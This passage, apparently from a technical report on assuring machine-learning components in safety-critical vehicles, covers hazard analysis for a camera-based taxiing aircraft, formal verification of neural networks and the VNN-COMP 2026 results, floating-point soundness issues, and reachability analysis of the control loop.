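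The central concept is functional insufficiency, which has two kinds. An insufficiency of specification means that the requirements are wrong or incomplete, as with the Mars lander. A performance insufficiency means that the technology is not good enough. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the limited range of a radar sensor as an example. TaxiNet's trouble with shadows is a performance insufficiency, but it is also an insufficiency of specification if the requirements omitted operation in shadow.

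An insufficiency causes harm only when a triggering condition activates it. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a triggering condition for a trained component is a combination of conditions in the scene. When a network fails to detect an object, the combination includes the object itself and another factor, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance. For TaxiNet, it is a clear sky, the sun at a certain height and a heading that puts the shadow in the camera's view. A test team that varies one condition at a time can easily miss such a combination.

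ISO describes how a triggering condition can lead to an accident. The condition makes a component's output wrong, the wrong output contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, and harm follows if the surroundings are dangerous and nobody regains control in time. For example, in a car with a motorway driving assistant and a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention, an accident happens only if one triggering condition causes a steering error, another causes the camera to misjudge the driver's attention, and the driver is inattentive at that moment.

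ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes the work as identifying unknown hazards so that they become known, then mitigating known hazards so that they become safe situations. The noon shadow, for example, was an unknown hazardous scenario until Fremont and colleagues ran their simulations.

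*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) summarises the standard as requiring developers to evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios explicitly and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Developers must also define "low enough" in advance. ISO gives two examples of such an acceptance criterion. One is an accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics. The other is that an unwanted steering movement by a lane-keeping assistant might be acceptable if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of side wind.

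*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of unknown hazardous scenarios as the standard's original contribution. This treatment is more honest than presenting a hazard list as complete, but it makes much of the safety argument depend on statistics instead of analysis.

### From operating conditions to data and numbers

Engineers can search for triggering conditions more systematically if they break the ODD into parameters. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants them to do this for the whole system and, in finer detail, for the trained component, and to trace the component's parameters back to the system's. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that EASA does not prescribe a method, and propose one based on tables. They tested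 it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of advice for pilots, and report a more detailed ODD than earlier work had produced for the same task.

The two levels differ because the network receives only pixels. "6 am to 6 pm" is a sensible condition for an airport, but the image depends on the sun's position relative to the camera. The table translates the conditions that Fremont and colleagues used, with illustrative bands.

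| Condition for the aircraft | Effect on the picture | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 am to 6 pm | Brightness, glare, position of shadows | 7 bands of sun height, 12 of sun direction |
| Six types of cloud | Contrast, presence of shadows | All 6 types |
| With or without rain | Drops on the lens, reflections | Both |
| Up to 8 metres from the line | Position of the line | 16 bands of 1 metre |
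| Heading within 30 degrees of the line | Slant of the line | 6 bands of 10 degrees |

A complete dataset would need images for 7 × 12 × 6 × 2 × 16 × 6 = 96,768 combinations of parameter values. Covering every pair of values would take fewer images but could miss the shadow, which depends on three parameters: sun height, sun direction and cloud. Those three have only 7 × 12 × 6 = 504 combinations, so a good hazard analysis can show where full coverage is worth the effort. Werner and colleagues also want the component's ODD to contain the distribution of each parameter, because the data should be representative as well as complete. A dataset with equally many images of every combination would be complete but would over-represent rare weather.

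Hazard studies often leave the numbers in their requirements open. In the handbook's braking example, Leveson and Thomas require the brakes to act within "TBD seconds" of touchdown. Engineers have to work out the number from the physics of the system.

The second row of the STPA table can serve as an example. In plain words, the network must not make the aircraft steer away from the line. To make this precise, take an aircraft that is at least 1.5 metres to the right of the line, Boeing's limit, and parallel to it. If the network's errors are δp and δθ, the controller sets

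φ = −0.74(p + δp) − 0.44δθ.

The aircraft steers right only if φ is positive, which means p < −δp − 0.59δθ. If the errors are never larger than E metres and H degrees in either direction, the right-hand side is at most E + 0.59H. The unsafe control action is therefore impossible from 1.5 metres outwards if

E + 0.59H ≤ 1.5.

The tolerances in the safety case for the taxiing aircraft, 0.5 metres and 2 degrees, give a sum of about 1.7 and fail this test, although they were good enough for the pilots' limit of 2 metres. Reducing the heading tolerance to 1.6 degrees lowers the sum to about 1.45. For every image in the ODD, the estimated position must now be within 0.5 metres of the truth and the estimated heading within 1.6 degrees. A program can check this for any image with a known true position. The requirement rules out one unsafe command, but engineers still have to analyse the aircraft's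 motion to show that it stays near the line.

Sometimes the calculation shows that the ODD has to change. At 5 metres per second and 30° to the line, the aircraft moves sideways at 5 × sin 30° = 2.5 metres per second, so it is 2 metres off the line after 0.8 seconds. The camera takes only one picture a second, so if the system takes over just after a picture, even a perfect network would respond too late. With one second allowed for the next picture and another for the steering to take effect, the starting heading θ must satisfy 2 × 5 × sin θ ≤ 2, so θ can be at most 11.5°. The safety case above requires each run to start on the centreline but does not restrict the heading, so its context C1 needs this limit.

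### The problem of completeness

None of these methods can show that its list of hazards is complete. A fault tree contains only the causes that analysts thought of, and the 96,768 combinations are complete only for the parameters in the table. The table has no row for painted markings, so the combinations omit the case where the lines disappear at a crossing runway. Analysts also tend to draw on earlier lists. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a study of an aircraft with a neural network controller, took its first three hazards from previous research and the fourth from requirements for an automatic system that prevents crashes into the ground. Reusing earlier work is good practice, but it works less well for hazards that only new technology creates.

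One way to miss fewer causes of hazards is to use several different methods. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods had found and many more. But they helped to develop STPA, and even a longer list of causes may be incomplete.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a broader evaluation sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA experts took part, along with others from EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They applied STPA to real systems that other teams had already assessed by standard methods. The organisers then compared both sets of results with safety problems that had occurred in operation, which neither group knew about. Participants using STPA found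 real flaws in design, requirements and operation that the other teams had overlooked.

This is better evidence than a comparison of list lengths, because the operational problems provide an independent check. But the eleven key findings are participants' judgements, not counts of the hazards each method found. One is that most participants thought STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but they said this after two crashes had made those problems public. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. The exercises were limited in scope, and Thomas and Van Houdt say that success depends on an experienced facilitator, so a company without one might do less well. The study supports using STPA alongside the older methods more strongly than it supports replacing them.

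Comparing the lists of two independent teams can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The teams together have found 46, so four are missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same hazards, which is likely when they share training and experience.

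Another response is to learn from tests and operation. ISO 21448 has a chapter on the period after a vehicle goes on sale, when operation can uncover previously unknown hazards. Physical tests can reveal problems earlier. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe 20 formal requirements for a robot arm that catches space debris. Some looked satisfactory in simulation, but tests on a physical rig showed hardware limitations. Relying on field data, however, exposes the public to a hazard before engineers learn of it, and rare hazards may take years to appear.

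Engineers can also write down the assumptions their list depends on. This gives other people something specific to check, although it does not make the list complete. If the safety case for the taxiing aircraft had included the assumption "a painted centreline is visible along the whole route", a surveyor walking the route would have found it false at the crossing runway.

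## Proving properties of a trained neural network

The hazard analysis of the taxiing aircraft requires its network to estimate position to within 0.5 metres and heading to within 1.6 degrees of the true values for every image in the ODD. Tests can check this only for the images in the test set. Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once, provided that someone can specify those inputs exactly.

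### The question a verifier answers

A trained network is a function f that turns an input x, a list of numbers, into an output f(x). An engineer specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Most verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y, and report a proof once they have shown that none exists.

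Local robustness is the special case in which X contains every input whose values each differ from those of one known input x₀ by at most a small amount ε. For a classifier, Y contains the outputs that give the correct class of x₀ the highest score. For TaxiNet, Y could contain all position estimates within 0.5 metres of where the camera took the picture.

### A network with two hidden units

A very small network is enough to show how the methods work. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and it calculates

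h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 3. The simplest method, interval bounds, works out a range for each quantity in turn. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same holds for h₂, so y is at most 4. This bound neither proves nor refutes the requirement. It is too loose because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1, so they cannot both be 2 at once.

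A second method bounds each unit by a straight line instead of a fixed range. For any z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is at most z/2 + 1. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which proves the requirement. But these lines could not prove y ≤ 2.5, although that is also true.

An exact answer requires splitting the problem into cases according to which ReLU units are active. A unit is active when its input is positive, in which case it passes the input on; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Within each case the network is linear, so its maximum is easy to find.

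| h₁ | h₂ | y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

This proves y ≤ 2, and no smaller limit would be correct, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 2.

A sound verifier reports a property as proved only if it is true of the network analysed. All three methods are sound. Given enough time, a complete method also always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The case split is complete, while interval bounds and straight-line bounds are incomplete because they sometimes end without an answer. Random testing can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist.

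Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with case splits. To prove y ≤ 2, the verifier first splits on h₁. If h₁ is inactive, y equals h₂, and the interval bound of 2 proves the property without a split on h₂. If h₁ is active, the bounds are still too loose, so the verifier also splits on h₂. It therefore examines three cases instead of four, and in a larger network one good bound can eliminate millions of cases.

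### Why the exact problem is hard

A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case.

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard because the network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose each variable in the puzzle is 0 (false) or 1 (true), and one condition is "a or b or not c". The unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, but the expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Let y be the sum of one such unit for every condition and one such expression for every variable. Then y can reach 0 only if some assignment of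 true and false satisfies all the conditions. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether y > 0 for every input could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly, and solving these puzzles is a standard NP-complete problem.

This result concerns the worst case. Networks trained for a practical purpose are often much easier to verify, but nobody can tell how hard a particular one is without trying.

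### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to verify prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified avionics had enough memory. The 45 networks that replaced the table needed less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU units across six hidden layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

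Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU unit by two variables, its values before and after the max operation, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. The algorithm then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. As it runs, it tightens the bounds on all variables, which often shows that a unit can be in only one state. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

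| Situation and required behaviour | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Each proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
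| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for 1 network | 11 hours |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 1.5 million case splits in total, while a single network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of unit states.

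The 35 counterexamples in the second row resulted from a problem with the requirement. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Experts later judged this behaviour acceptable. The proved properties are much weaker than "the aircraft avoids collisions". A network that never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead could still recommend the wrong turn.

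### The state of the art in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools and 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 questions (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the question sets.

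| Question set | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
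| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification tools have become much faster since Reluplex. Three of them answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for the first property in its results table. Faster hardware explains some of the difference, but better bounds also matter, since one of the three tools, PyRAT, completed dozens of the proofs in under three seconds each.

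The tasks also cover properties other than robustness. Collins Aerospace supplied the networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* also demonstrated formal methods on this application. Some of the properties to be checked are monotonicity properties, which require the estimate to move in only one direction when an input rises. Others require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie within given ranges. Engineers can derive such properties from what they know about wear. The competition's new file format can also describe properties that involve several networks, or several runs of the same network.

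The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to prove properties of a network. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG16, some of which allow only a single pixel to change, but did not resolve 77 of 200 properties for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than ReLU networks, and these operations are harder to bound. The full-size TaxiNet has about two million parameters, fewer than the networks that sort photographs into 100 classes. But it has about 100 layers, while those networks have around 20, and bounds tend to loosen with every layer.

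The overall rate of 94% depends heavily on which questions people submitted. Some sets exclude images for which a basic method already finds a proof, so their results understate how often verification succeeds on ordinary images. In the set with the moving camera, by contrast, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second covers in two millionths of a second.

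### Images that nobody can specify

For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write the input set X as ranges of distances, angles and speeds. For a network that takes camera images, X would have to be the set of all pixel arrays that show, for example, a centreline or a pedestrian. Nobody can write down such a set, because a program that could decide for every possible array whether it shows a pedestrian would already be a perfect pedestrian detector.

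*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes specifications that concern the network's result instead. If s is the car's true distance from the centre of the lane and ŝ is the network's estimate, the requirement could be |s − ŝ| ≤ r for some tolerance r. The paper calls such a relation a perception contract. The taxiing network's requirement has the same form. A neural network verifier cannot check this requirement directly, because it relates the output to the true position, and the network's input contains only pixels.

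Researchers therefore prove robustness around sample images whose correct answers they know. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. Some developers use special training methods to raise it. Ladner and colleagues report the following values for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

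| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 84% | 66% |
| 8/255 | 57% | 35% |

On this scale, 1 is the difference between black and white. Even for changes of less than 1% of that range, about a third of the test images have no proof of a correct and stable answer. Allowing changes of 3% reduces certified accuracy to 35%, and the robust training also lowers ordinary accuracy. Classifying CIFAR-10 images is harder than finding a painted line, so the figures for a taxiing network could be better. Even so, robustness proofs can fall far short of a requirement that covers every image.

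A proof around a sample image applies to a new image only if every pixel is close to the corresponding pixel in the sample. For example, if the proofs for the small TaxiNet network allow each pixel to change by up to 0.06 around 1,000 test images, they cover a new image only if all 128 of its pixels are within 0.06 of those in a single test image. The developer can measure how often this happens by taking another set of images and counting those that are covered. If hardly any are, the proofs can support G5, the claim in the aircraft's safety case about the network's accuracy, but cannot replace the image tests.

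### Putting an image generator in front of the network

To include the true position in a formal property, researchers train a second network, called a generator, to produce an image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and a few numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. They then connect the generator to the network under test and verify the two as a single network. This combined network takes the true position as an input and produces the estimate or command as an output, so a perception contract becomes an ordinary statement about X and Y.

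The competition's taxiing questions use this construction, which comes from the 2021 work on generative models that also supplied the aircraft's one-line controller. The combined network has only four inputs: the cross-track error, the heading error and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent variation in the surroundings. The verifier must determine whether the network's output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula throughout a region of these inputs. Nine tools solved all 60 questions, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. Engineers can use such formulas in place of the network when analysing the aircraft's motion.

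Another set of questions tests a contract that requires a distance estimate to stay within a permitted range. A generator produces a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from that picture. The best tools proved that the contract holds in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. A counterexample could come from a poor estimate or from a generator that drew the vehicle at the wrong distance.

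The same ambiguity affects the proofs. They cover only the images that the generator can produce, so someone must also argue that these include everything the camera will see. If the generator's training pictures contained no shadow of the aircraft, it will probably never draw one, and a proof would not cover the problem that occurred shortly after noon. The approach replaces a specification that is impossible to write with a model that engineers can at least test, for example by comparing generated images with real ones.

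### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Many verifiers reason about a network as if it calculated with real numbers. A computer uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so it rounds after almost every operation. The result can depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit format,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

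The format cannot represent 100,000,001, so the 1 disappears in the first line. Two computers that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point error can invalidate a proof. They took a trained network that a complete verifier had reported as robust around certain inputs, and developed an efficient search for inputs that contradicted these reports. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. Katz and colleagues had acknowledged the risk in 2017 for their verifier, Reluplex, which uses floating-point numbers for speed. Reluplex measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restores its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. They say this increases confidence but does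 not guarantee soundness.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that a verifier's bounds can miss the output of a deployed network even when the verifier rounds them all outwards. Outward rounding guarantees that the bounds contain the result of exact arithmetic, but the deployed computer may produce a rounded output that lies outside them. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

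An attacker built these networks, and a network trained honestly on pictures of taxiways is unlikely to contain such a switch. A developer can also leave a margin. If a proof limits the position error to 0.49 metres, rounding would have to shift the estimate by at least a centimetre to break the 0.5-metre limit. But the developer still needs evidence that rounding in this network, on this computer, stays below a centimetre, because large weights can turn a tiny rounding error into a complete change of output, as in the sum above. A certifier should be more cautious about a network from an outside supplier, since the developer cannot vouch for how it was made.

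The most direct solution is to fix the order and precision of every operation on the aircraft's computer and verify that exact calculation. Szász and colleagues argue that this is significantly harder computationally, so it may be practical only for smaller networks.

Rounding also complicates comparisons between verifiers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the exact conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it meets the conditions with no tolerance when the organisers run the network with a fixed version of the software.

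### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer in the main track. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. These counts combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, and only a false proof could lead a certifier to accept an unsafe network. Some false proofs may also go uncounted, because the organisers usually notice one only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

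A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties in the vision transformer set, while the overall winner reported 123. The designers of this set had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a program that answered "proved" every time would also have received a perfect score. Nobody produced a counterexample to any of ACT's answers on this set, but ACT made ten errors on other sets. A certifier could not tell from the score alone whether ACT had made a real advance or had a bug.

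A correct answer in the competition need not be a proof, either. SobolBox samples a network's behaviour and searches for its largest and smallest outputs. When it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, a result its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. It solved all 60 taxiing questions. Such results are useful, but in a safety case they belong with the test results.

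One way to look for bugs in verifiers is to test them on problems with known answers. The competition includes 100 networks that encode logic puzzles, similar to the one above, for which the designers know whether a solution exists. In another set, the designers hid counterexamples so that common search methods would miss them, and α,β-CROWN made its one error there. Developers can also compare a verifier's bounds with actual runs of the network. If a verifier gave the bound y ≤ 1.5 for the two-unit network, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would expose the mistake, because it gives y = 2. ACT performs checks of this kind, but they evidently did not catch all its errors.

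A stronger approach is to check each proof separately. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof-producing verifier provides something similar for the opposite answer: a certificate that lists the cases it considered and the inequalities that settle each one. For y ≤ 2 in the two-unit network, the certificate would contain three cases:

- Both units are active, so y = 2x₁. Since x₁ ≤ 1, y ≤ 2.
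- Only h₁ is active, so y = x₁ + x₂. Since x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, y ≤ 2.
- h₁ is inactive, so y = h₂. Since x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2, h₂ ≤ 2 and so y ≤ 2.

A separate program checks that the cases cover every possibility and that each inequality follows. It can calculate with exact fractions. Because it needs none of the techniques that make the search fast, it can be short enough for people to review thoroughly. The certifier then has to trust this checker instead of the verifier.

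Certificates become more attractive as verifiers grow harder to review. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came second in 2026 with no recorded errors. A certificate would be convincing regardless of who or what wrote the verifier.

The competition does not yet require certificates for proofs, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. One obstacle is the size of the certificates. Reluplex's 41 proofs of the first ACAS Xu property averaged about 37,000 case splits, and a certificate would have to account for every case that the verifier could not eliminate in some shorter way. A certificate also relies on the proof's model of arithmetic. If the proof treats the network's calculations as exact, even a perfect checker confirms only that the property holds in exact arithmetic, and the developer still has to show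 that rounding on the aircraft's computer cannot break it.

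## Proving the safety of the whole control loop

The aircraft can leave the pavement even when the network meets its specification, because the outcome also depends on the controller, the timing and the physics. The third premise of the safety argument covers the step from the network's properties to the behaviour of the whole system.

Even a perfect network is not enough for the taxiing aircraft. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the aircraft's front and back wheels are 5 metres apart, so at 5 metres per second a steering angle of φ degrees turns it by about φ degrees each second. Suppose it starts on the centreline, pointing 11.5 degrees to the right, just after the camera has taken a picture. From the next picture on, the controller φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ receives the exact position p and heading θ.

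| Time | Distance right of the line | Heading | Steering until the next picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 11.5° | 0° |
| 1 s | 1.00 m | 11.5° | −5.8° |
| 2 s | 1.74 m | 5.7° | −3.8° |
| 3 s | 2.07 m | 1.9° | −2.4° |
| 4 s | 2.14 m | −0.5° | −1.4° |

The aircraft drifts to 2.14 metres, beyond the pilots' limit of 2 metres. The rough calculation in the hazard analysis had allowed a starting heading of 11.5 degrees because it assumed the steering would take effect in one second, but the turn takes nearly three.

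### Searching for failures in simulation

The easiest way to examine a whole loop is to simulate it and look for failures. Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI, a toolkit that chooses test conditions, runs a flight simulator and scores each run by how far the aircraft was from violating its requirement. A search algorithm can use these scores to find conditions that bring the aircraft closer to a violation, which it could not do with only pass or fail results. Boeing did not tell the researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

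After finding the failures, they retrained the network in several ways and repeated the tests.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Conditions drawn at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better where another runway crosses, but worse than the previous two elsewhere on the runway. When the researchers trained the 82% network further on more images of the crossing, its success rate fell to 73%. Fixing a known weakness in the network can evidently make the whole loop less reliable.

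Search methods can also work backwards from the accident. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) combines a simulator with a calculation of the states that lead to failure, and looks for image sequences that make the whole system fail. This avoids collecting images that the network misreads without affecting the aircraft.

A proof about the loop, unlike a search, has to cover all starting states and all permitted errors at once.

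### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could be in at each moment. For the taxiing aircraft, it works as follows:

1. Choose the set of starting positions and headings.
2. Bound the estimates that the network can produce in those states.
3. Bound the steering angles that the controller can choose for those estimates.
4. Use the equations of motion to bound the next positions and headings.
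5. Repeat from step 2 until the end of the run, and check that no set contains an unsafe state.

The sets must include every state the model can reach, but they may also include states it cannot reach. If they contain no unsafe states, then no trajectory of the model enters an unsafe state.

If we take the network's accuracy as given, we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts on the line with a heading of at most 8 degrees to either side, again just after a picture. The estimates are off by at most 0.5 metres and 1.6 degrees, so these errors can change the steering angle by at most 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 1.6 = 1.07 degrees. For angles this small, sin θ and tan φ are almost proportional to the angles, so the equations are almost linear.

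The simplest method keeps one range for the position and one for the heading after each step. Its results are in the middle column.

| Time | Largest distance, separate ranges | Largest distance, whole history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.70 m | 0.70 m |
| 2 s | 1.27 m | 1.27 m |
| 3 s | 1.69 m | 1.62 m |
| 4 s | 2.05 m | 1.81 m |
| 5 s | 2.39 m | 1.90 m |
| 6 s | 2.74 m | 1.93 m |
| 7 s | 3.11 m | 1.91 m |

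After four seconds, this method can no longer rule out a violation of the 2-metre limit. Its ranges allow the aircraft to be as far right as possible while also pointing as far right as possible. The real aircraft cannot be in that state, because the controller has been turning it back to the left. Using separate ranges for position and heading discards this connection between them, and the loss grows with each step.

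The right-hand column keeps the connection by writing the position as one expression in the starting heading and all the errors since then. After six seconds the largest possible distance is

0.161 × 8 + 0.598 × 1.07 ≈ 1.93 metres.

The first term comes from the starting heading and the second from five pictures with the worst permitted errors. The effect of the starting heading later fades, and the bound settles at about 1.45 metres. The limit also holds between pictures. This proves G4, the safety case's claim about the controller, for a linear model of the aircraft, even if the errors change from picture to picture. The safety case must use the tighter heading tolerance of 1.6 degrees and limit the starting heading to 8 degrees.

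### Reachability with a network in the loop

A trained network is not linear, so a verifier has to bound its output at every step. One group put an image generator in front of the small TaxiNet network and computed these bounds by dividing the starting states into 128 × 128 cells and analysing each separately. Akinwande and colleagues replace the generator with what they call a stochastic world model, which generates an image from the state of the vehicle and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting. The extra inputs to the older generators had no physical meaning, so nobody could say which conditions a proof over a range of those inputs covered.

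The largest taxiing world model scored 0.904 for structural similarity (1 means identical) on images it had not seen in training, while the older generators scored at most 0.855. The team used taxiing only to compare images, and tested its verification procedure on a simulated car that must stop before an obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away, at up to 30 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from camera images, and a second sets the brakes 20 times a second.

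The procedure divides the starting states into 10,000 cells. For each cell, it first simulates samples, since one crash rules out a proof of safety. It then runs forward reachability analysis, splits cells that remain undecided, and tries analysing several steps as one expression. Finally, it works backwards from the collision to check whether the remaining sets could lead to it.

| Camera model | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | Processor hours |
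|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generator, greyscale | Earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Older generator, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The backward step settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells in the greyscale case. The team had so far analysed only three of the undecided colour cells.

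The car crashes in 35% of the cells, but the networks cause few of these crashes. In nearly a third of the starting states, no controller could prevent the collision, because the car's strongest deceleration is 7.93 metres per second squared and it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. The safety argument therefore needs something other than the controller to keep the car out of those states.

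A more serious limitation of the colour result is that it uses a simpler distance-estimating network than the original benchmark did, because verifiers still perform poorly on attention, the central operation of transformers. In a separate trial limited to 10 processor hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and only 10 with the original. But the original network's average distance error was less than half that of the simpler one, so a developer who chooses the network that is easier to verify may get less accurate distance estimates.

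### Contracts between components

The hand calculation bounded the aircraft's position on the assumption that the network's estimates were accurate, without analysing the network itself. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers divide a system in this way and write a contract for each component, stating what it guarantees and under which assumptions. The system is safe if each component fulfils its contract and the contracts together imply the safety requirement.

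Mitra and colleagues describe two tasks for a perception contract, the agreed relation between true and estimated states. The first is to show conformance, meaning that the camera and network satisfy the relation. The second is to show correctness, meaning that the rest of the system is safe whenever the relation holds. Showing correctness involves no images, so engineers can use decades of work on control systems that have no learned components.

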